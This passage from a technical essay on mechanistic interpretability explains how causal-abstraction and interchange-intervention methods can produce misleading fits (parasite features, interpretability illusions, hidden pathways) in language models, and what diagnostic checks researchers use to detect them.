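The same thing happened with language models. In the indirect object task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first person named. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

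Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm with all four, and the fit was perfect for the untrained versions at every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit later in training. The linear map came close only at the end, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's.

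An untrained model violates the fifth assumption because it can't solve the task. The fit is still possible because interchange intervention accuracy only counts answers after swaps. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that neither sentence produces, and the map can translate this combination into activations that lead to the right name. Without a swap, the same model would answer at chance. Researchers should therefore always report a network's ordinary accuracy next to its interchange intervention accuracy.

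In the most worrying experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use different formulas. Let a, b and c be three comparisons between objects. One network used (a AND b) OR (b AND c), and the other used b AND (a OR c). These formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Linear maps identified the right formula in both networks. It scored almost perfectly in the second layer, where the network was trained to store the intermediate steps, while the wrong formula scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

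The earlier conclusion, that GPT-2 small solves a logic puzzle with one formula and not with an equivalent one, therefore depends on having searched only for rotations.

### What a successful swap shows

The score depends on both the network and the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can produce a perfect score with almost any network. People often conclude that a model must use a concept when swapping a state changes the answer as the graph predicts, but the theorem shows that this conclusion also requires the map to have only located the concept, not computed it.

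Other kinds of evidence don't have this problem. Experiments that edit the text need no alignment map, so they still show how the answer depends on the text. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do translate activations, but their training doesn't use the proposed graph, so it can't tailor the translation to that graph's predictions.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. There are several ways to supply such an assumption or do without one.

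### Allowing only linear maps

Restricting maps to rotations avoids the theorem, and it gave the right result in the experiment with two formulas. We would also expect it to work because each component of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. The next layer may be unable to use information that only a complicated function can extract.

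If the linear representation hypothesis is wrong, a search restricted to linear maps will miss concepts that the network uses. The restriction also makes interchange interventions a poor test of the hypothesis, because using only linear maps presupposes it. Nor is the restriction a complete safeguard, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of a concept.

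In a competition to locate causal variables in language models, entrants tried more flexible maps by extending distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. The organisers warned in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that such functions are highly expressive and may be able to locate almost anything.

At least one kind of network clearly uses a non-linear code. Researchers trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size along that direction, much as one number can store several digits. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences are stored along the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

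In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody knew of such a case in a pretrained large language model. They kept this remark in a revision that cites papers from 2026, but several newer results are relevant to it.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop. They moved the activations from one day to another, either around the loop or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in between when the activations followed the loop, but the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely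 than any day. Across four such tasks, the curved paths kept the model's outputs on average 2.8 times closer to its natural ones than the straight paths did.

This shows that the representation is curved, but a rotation might still isolate it. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the loop inside a flat, 64-dimensional subspace. An interchange intervention could replace all the values in that subspace with those from another question, and the result would still lie on the loop. The curve matters more when researchers choose the new values themselves. For example, the point halfway between "no light sensitivity" and "strong light sensitivity" may not mean "mild". *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found substantial curvature in language models and concluded that purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate.

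*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) contradicts the remark more directly. It reports using an invertible non-linear map to change a language model's behaviour through a non-linear feature. But strong linear methods were about as effective in that test, although they had to edit far more places. Given the theorem, we would also expect a flexible invertible map to succeed even if the feature did not exist.

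*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the recurrent networks and the circular representation of weekdays among the counterexamples to a strict form of the hypothesis. So there is now at least one direct challenge to Geiger, Harding and Icard's remark. But none of these results clearly shows a concept that a language model uses, that no rotation can isolate, and that the non-linear map didn't create.

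### Charging for complexity

We could also allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results suggest that this could work, because the trained models needed much simpler maps than the untrained ones. We could then plot accuracy against complexity instead of reporting a single score.

The theory gives no rule for weighing a map's accuracy against its number of layers. A one-layer map with 85% accuracy may be better or worse evidence than a four-layer map with 97%. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes. Some limited a probe's capacity to memorise, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others measured how short a description of the data the probe allowed. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved.

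A rough check is to compare the map's complexity with that of the graph it supports. The headache graph is a short logical rule, and a map with eight layers could easily compute the rule itself. A map more complex than its graph is therefore suspect, but a simple map could also be computing the rule, because "light sensitivity and not fever" is easy to compute.

### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues tested maps on new inputs in all their main experiments, and the misleading maps still passed. The map in the proof would not, because it is a giant lookup table and is useless for inputs outside the table. In the experiment with two formulas, the objects were random lists of numbers, so practically all the test objects were new. The map had learned something general that also worked for the wrong formula.

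For the indirect object task, the main test used new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues also ran a more revealing test, in which they trained the map with one set of names and tested it with another. They could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but for the trained model the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. In the main text, they report only that the map failed to generalise, which obscures this difference. The results in the appendix may be the paper's best evidence that a good test can distinguish a real fit from an artificial one.

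But this is only one task and one change of inputs. Sutter and colleagues do not report a similar test for the two formulas. It would be most useful there, because both networks had learned the task and only the explanation was wrong. For the headache classifier, a comparable test would be to train the map on posts that mention lamps and sunlight, then test it on posts that mention screens or use the word "photophobia".

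### Comparing with untrained networks

If a map fits an untrained network as well as the trained one, its score is no evidence of what the network learned. The eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly both before and after training on the indirect object task, so it fails this test, but the linear map provides some evidence because its accuracy rose as the model learned. In the same comparison in the study of Alpaca, the rotations for an untrained network failed completely on new prompts.

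Comparing against an untrained network has two weaknesses. It can show that training changed something, but not that the change matches this graph rather than an equivalent one, because both formulas might fit the trained network better than the untrained one by the same margin. An untrained network can also be too easy to fit, because random weights preserve nearly everything about the input, whereas trained networks tend to discard details or make them very faint. The two smallest Pythia models were harder to fit after training than before, so subtracting the untrained score would give them a negative result. Sutter and colleagues suggest that by the end of training, these models' activations had become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information.

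### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but argue that it is less damaging than it looks. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, with the translation taken from an agreed class. If that class contains every invertible translation, every large enough network implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this consequence, but argue that a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining anything.

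The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that on a naive account of computation, it is trivial for a physical object to implement an algorithm. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation and influence one another in the same way. The new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement.

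Their own example is a circuit that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. One component compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No component compares the second pair, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine what the result of that comparison would be. A translation can therefore turn this circuit into one that compares each pair separately. Intervening on the first comparison in the translated circuit requires changing how the other component of the original circuit works. Such interventions control the answer perfectly, but most people would hesitate to say that the original circuit compares both pairs.

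Geiger, Harding and Icard think this hesitation is about explanation. They say such a translation would be about all we could ask for if we only wanted to control one fixed system on a fixed set of inputs. But we usually want to predict how the system will handle new inputs and how further training will change it. They imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces. If the child really checks whether the items in each pair are the same, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down. A contrived translation gives us no reason to expect this, because it has no connection to how the child would process an arrow. They cite research in which locating variables with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

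This suits the hospital, which needs to know how the classifier will handle its next patients, but it helps the employer less. P and Q give every CV the same rating, so we can't decide between their graphs by testing new CVs, but we might by further training. If we taught Q to judge degrees without regard to gender, its bias would probably disappear, whereas P already judges degrees fairly and would stay biased.

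They also point out a difficulty with saying that a network gets a concept wrong. In the earlier case of the headache at a concert, we want to say that the state for light sensitivity switches on by mistake. But in a graph that fits the classifier exactly, the concept would be "light sensitivity or a headache near bright lights", and the state would be correct. We can call this a mistake only if we prefer the simpler graph, even though it fits slightly worse. A perfect fit is therefore not always the best explanation, which is another reason not to use a flexible map to get one.

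One of their reassurances is too strong. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary translations strikingly hard to obtain, and that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. This is true of the graph that stores the first object, but such networks learned nearly perfect translations for the other graphs of that task and for the indirect object task.

### Several graphs for the same network

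Even with sensible restrictions, more than one graph may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite, Méloux, Maniu and others showed that many different algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit several different parts of it.

A rotation is enough for this to happen. Classifier P stores the degree d and the gender g separately, and its output is d + 0.5g. We can rotate the coordinates so that the first one points in the direction in which d + 0.5g increases fastest. The output then depends only on that coordinate, so swapping it always gives the base CV the rating of the source CV. Q's graph predicts the same result for swaps of "perceived quality of the degree", so P passes every test of that concept.

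This success is as trivial as that of the earlier addition graph that stores only the total. But if the employer saw only the label and the perfect score, they would wrongly conclude that P judges men's degrees more favourably. Also testing a more detailed graph, with separate coordinates for degree and gender, can catch this mistake. P passes this test too, but Q fails it if its map has to be a rotation.

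*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map isn't unique either, even for a given network and graph. Some differences between the possible maps are harmless. For example, if one coordinate represents light sensitivity, doubling all its values changes nothing of interest.

### Changes of coordinates that keep concepts apart

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless. They consider concepts that each occupy a block, or group of coordinates. Some methods provide block identifiability, which means they can recover a block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates undetermined, so two training runs may describe the same block differently.

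Their theorem, from October 2026, starts with a fixed assignment of blocks to concepts. An invertible change of coordinates T preserves every constructive abstraction with these blocks exactly when

T = σ ∘ D.

D rewrites each block separately with any invertible function, and σ then reorders the coordinates. We also have to track where each block ends up. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

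An example with two variables shows what goes wrong when a change mixes blocks. Let x₁ be light sensitivity and x₂ fever, each 0 or 1, and let

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂),

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The new first coordinate means "exactly one of the two symptoms". No information is lost, since we can recover x₁ by applying ⊕ to the two new coordinates. But suppose we want to remove light sensitivity. For a patient with a fever, the first coordinate must now become 1, and for a patient without a fever it must become 0. What used to be setting a variable to a constant has become copying the value of fever. Reading off light sensitivity also requires both coordinates, so the two concepts no longer have separate cells. The new description is still an exact transformation, but the abstraction is no longer constructive.

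A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose one concept is x₁ ⊕ x₂ and another is x₃ ⊕ x₄. Combining x₃ with both x₁ and x₂ mixes the blocks, but x₃ cancels out, because

(x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂.

The theorem describes only the changes that are safe for every abstraction with the given blocks.

Whether a change keeps concepts separate depends on whether it mixes blocks, not on whether it is linear. Cubing the value of a unit is non-linear but harmless, because it stays within one block. The earlier rotation of network A by 20 degrees is linear, but it mixed light sensitivity with fever, so swapping a single unit no longer worked. Linearity still matters because it limits how much of the algorithm the map can compute by itself.

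Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders trained on artificial data. They translated a change in one concept into an edit of a block in a reference model, and transferred the edit to models from other training runs. The edited outputs were nearly correct, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the models reproduced unedited data. However, only four of the ten other models reproduced the data well enough to be included, and the models' design matched the process that generated the data.

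A similar transfer could help the hospital when its supplier retrains the classifier, because an edit that removes light sensitivity in the old version might also work in the new one. But the hospital would first need to find the right block for light sensitivity in the old version, which the theorem assumes is known. It would also have to choose among edits. If a block records how severe the light sensitivity is and what kind of light causes it, many settings may count as "absent", and the graph treats them all the same. Zaghw and colleagues chose the setting closest to the original activations.

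## Control tests: interventions that succeed by routes the model does not use

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, describes a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The key next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The experiment adds a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

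Suppose someone proposes a graph in which the subject's gender controls the verb's number, so that "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The graph is false of the model, but swaps can still seem to confirm it. Suppose a positive value on the model's own number direction makes the verb plural, and both sentences have the value −0.5 because their subjects are singular. If we write each state as (gender, number), the man's state is (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is (1, −0.5).

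An alignment map can use the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2. A swap along v moves the base state by the difference between the two states in that direction. Swapping from the woman to the man adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". Swapping from the man to the woman gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays "is". Both results match the false graph. They depend on a connection that exists only in the map, between the gender neuron, where the two sentences differ, and the number direction, which determines the verb.

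This map is a rotation, so restricting alignment maps to rotations doesn't rule out the problem. In the same way, a hospital could find that its classifier encodes the patient's sex and wrongly conclude that the diagnoses depend on it.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a closely related problem called an interpretability illusion. It also combines two directions. One, called disconnected, differs between the base and the source, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The other, called dormant, could change the answer but hardly varies between real inputs. A swap along the direction halfway between them uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

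Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the third unit's base value with its source value gives 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

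They then looked for illusions in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model has to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search to learn two directions for the order of the two names. One was inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the other was in the model's full state after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the original name and how often the answer changed. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

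| What the swap replaces | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The direction learned in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original preference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, which can't encode anything learned about names. They consider the direction in the full state faithful because it kept its effect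 in the same checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right. A swap can reduce a preference by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer.

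The reply also criticised an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They had trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The experiment therefore shows only that a swap can make the model return the source's answer.

The main objection was that a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part, because activations vary with the input and some of that variation usually lies in directions that the next component ignores. Wu and colleagues point out that even the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, has a disconnected part. When they removed that part, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

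That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Makelov and colleagues stretch it back to length one before the swap. The output is then 5 and nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues write that stretching would make the loss even larger. The illusory direction also gives 5, because when a network has a single output, only one direction affects it. Without the stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the right one. The check is therefore useless in the small network, and this supports the objection even though the 20% figure doesn't. In GPT-2, swapping the whole MLP is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how we split the direction.

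A concept graph is meant to describe how the model reached its predictions on real texts, and a pathway that is inactive on all of those texts played no part in those predictions. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this kind as an interesting discovery about the network's hidden structure, which is reasonable if we want to know what a network can be made to do.

### States the model never visits

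Interchange interventions take their values from real runs but can still combine those values in unnatural ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found divergence from natural states in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search on Alpaca's price-tagging task.

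Divergence is often harmless. Later layers may ignore the direction in which the state has moved, or respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Divergence does harm when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after the intervention. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small circuit chooses between classes A and B. Natural inputs from class A activate its first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to one input from class B, only the third unit became active, and the answer changed to A.

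An intervention may also give the expected output in the tests but fail in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, even though neither the edit nor the context would produce C alone.

A hidden pathway is an objection to the claim that we have found how the model normally works, but not to the claim that we can control its answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence between swapped and natural states by training the swaps to land near the average of natural states with the intended concept values. On Alpaca's task, a mild version of this training lowered divergence without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and they had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

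How far a swap lands from natural states is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a concept graph. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the benchmark prompts, and switching them off showed which successful swaps depended on them. On a pronoun task, the two usual measures of distance did worse than chance at telling these swaps from genuine successes, because the swaps that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states.

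Liu and Chen used a better test, limiting every unit downstream of the swap to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the model's decision disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units out of their range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

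The results also show that training strongly favours such pathways. When distributed alignment search was trained on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement at the last word, but only when the search was barred from the direction the model actually uses. Hidden pathways that drive units out of range may therefore be rare in ordinary use.

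### Parasite features

A false concept doesn't need a silent pathway. In the opening example, the model uses its number direction all the time. *Parasite Features* builds its definition on two directions:

- A discriminative direction separates texts that have some property from texts that don't.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when we move the state along it.

An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction, although the model itself doesn't connect the two. "Doesn't connect" is hard to define exactly, but the paper offers two conditions, either of which should generally be enough: the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The paper treats the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special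 case, since a parasite's discriminative direction may be one that the model uses for something else.

To see why linear maps allow this, write h_b and h_s for the base and source states. Swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map gives

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w.

The map measures the difference between the states along r and moves the base state along w. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, so the opening example needed a direction halfway between gender and number. Other linear maps can measure along the discriminative direction and add as much of the steering direction to w as needed.

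By the main theorem, such a map exists if there is a discriminative direction and a steering direction, and the texts are well enough separated. The separation condition requires a multiplier large enough for the difference between the two groups of texts to push any state across the boundary between outputs, but small enough that differences within a group never do.

For example, suppose the gender value lies between −1.1 and −0.9 for men and between 0.9 and 1.1 for women. The number value lies between −0.6 and −0.5, and the verb is singular below −0.1 and plural above 0.1. Raising the number value from −0.6 to the plural boundary takes 0.7, and the groups are at least 1.8 apart, so the multiplier must be more than 0.7/1.8 = 0.39. Two women differ by at most 0.2, and every state is at least 0.4 from the singular boundary, so the multiplier must be less than 0.4/0.2 = 2. Any multiplier between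 0.39 and 2 works. The corresponding theorem for rotations requires the groups to be further apart, because rotations can't amplify the difference, but this example satisfies it too.

The proof also requires the model to give the answer that the graph predicts when there is no intervention, which the stated conditions leave out. This requirement comes from the case where the base and the source are the same text, so the swap changes nothing. The model in the thought experiment doesn't meet it, because it outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter" and the graph predicts "are". A report of the model's ordinary accuracy would therefore expose this false graph, but it can't expose a parasite for a task the model does well.

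### Nonsense agreement and the carried one

The researchers tried the nonsense agreement task on Pythia-1B, which is good at both gender and number agreement. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then stretches them within a plane of two coordinates, and the swap replaces one of the two. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences. For pairs with the same gender, the training target was no change, which avoided the conflict with the model's ordinary answers. On new pairs, the swaps had a strong effect, as if the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. The effect was largest in layer 4.

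Plain rotations also had some effect in Pythia-1B, but less consistently. Qwen2-1.5B showed a similar difference between rotations and the more flexible map. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible map, so they may have found parasites too, but the paper doesn't settle this.

The second case had looked like a plausible discovery, unlike the claim that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. One hypothesis, from a well-known interpretability benchmark, is that it may add the way people learn to at school, by adding the ones digits and carrying a one to the tens if their sum exceeds 9. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find a state that behaves like this. A search with the more flexible map found one in layer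 20, and swapping it gave the predicted answers on new sums with high accuracy.

The researchers then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. It succeeded for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. When the carry is worth seven, for example, removing it from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 84. No sensible method of addition carries a seven, so the success with ten is poor evidence that Llama stores a carry there.

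They also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. After "The concert was impressive and rewarding", a swap from a sentence about breakfast pushed Llama towards calling the sentiment negative. On average, such swaps multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other one by 37. This imitation was less clean, because swaps between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the odds, by a factor of about four. Testing pairs that shouldn't change the answer would have revealed the fault.

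### Checking the route

The paper's diagnostics require access to the activations but no knowledge of the right graph. For a proposed concept, they work as follows.

1. **Sweep the learned plane.** Lay a grid of points over the plane that the map has found. For each point, take a random test prompt, move its state to that point, run the rest of the model and record how much the output changes. Then mark where the states of unmodified prompts lie.

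For the carried 1, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving a sum's state from one group to the other therefore had no effect on the answer, which rose or fell by ten only when the state moved at right angles to the line between the groups. This is strong evidence against the claim that the plane holds the carry.

2. **Compare with a known feature.** Repeat the sweep for a concept that the model certainly uses. For ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The sweep can therefore give a favourable result, and the bad one for the carry isn't just a product of the method. The angle in the picture is less informative than the regions, because the map stretches the plane and so can change angles.

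3. **Ablate the plane.** Remove it from the activations and see whether the model can still do the task. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. About 45% of random pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost all information about carrying should get far more sums wrong.

4. **Add a task the model should not be able to do.** Train the same kind of map, with similar data, on a nonsense rule such as carrying a seven. If it succeeds about as often as the map for the proposed concept, the original score says little about the model.

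The researchers caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so the small drop after ablation is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the plane, but not proof. Even if Llama doesn't need this plane, it may compute the same concept elsewhere, so a result like this counts against the proposed location but not necessarily against the graph.

A large drop does not confirm that the model uses the concept either. In the opening example, removing the plane of gender and number would ruin the model's number agreement, even though the model does not use gender for that agreement.

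A successful nonsense task removes a reason to believe the graph but doesn't disprove it, because Llama might still represent the carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't find. For the headache classifier, a suitable nonsense rule would be that patients who own a dog have migraine. The hospital should first edit some posts to confirm that mentioning a dog doesn't affect the diagnosis. If a map can then make dog ownership control the diagnosis as effectively as light sensitivity does, the hospital shouldn't rely on the swaps for light sensitivity.

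### Comparing a part with the whole

As a further check, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it can't create a connection between unrelated directions. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the opening example, swapping from the woman to the man along the halfway direction raises the number value by 1, and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1. Copying both coordinates leaves the number unchanged, which is correct because the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

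Swapping a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews and measured each swap as a percentage of the effect of replacing the entire review. Copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had about 10% of that effect, while swapping a direction found by distributed alignment search had 86%. When they held the later attention patterns fixed, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared, so most of it depended on changing where the model attends.

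The usual training objective keeps rewarding interventions for pushing the output further towards the intended answer, even beyond the effect the network itself produces. Training them to match that effect instead removed most of the excess, both inside networks and just before the output. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that the network uses a concept.

This check measures only the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass it. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction passes because it has the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2, the direction they consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so a moderate excess is no reason to reject a concept graph. A clear effect is more serious where copying the whole state does nothing, because it suggests that the training created the route. Even then,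 the model may store another copy of the information elsewhere in the text, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also copy the state together with one other part of the sentence.

The comparison works best with texts that differ only in the concept. Copying the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 could transfer the other digits as well as the carry. To test light sensitivity, the hospital should use pairs of posts that agree on fever and facial pressure, so that copying the whole state doesn't change those symptoms too.
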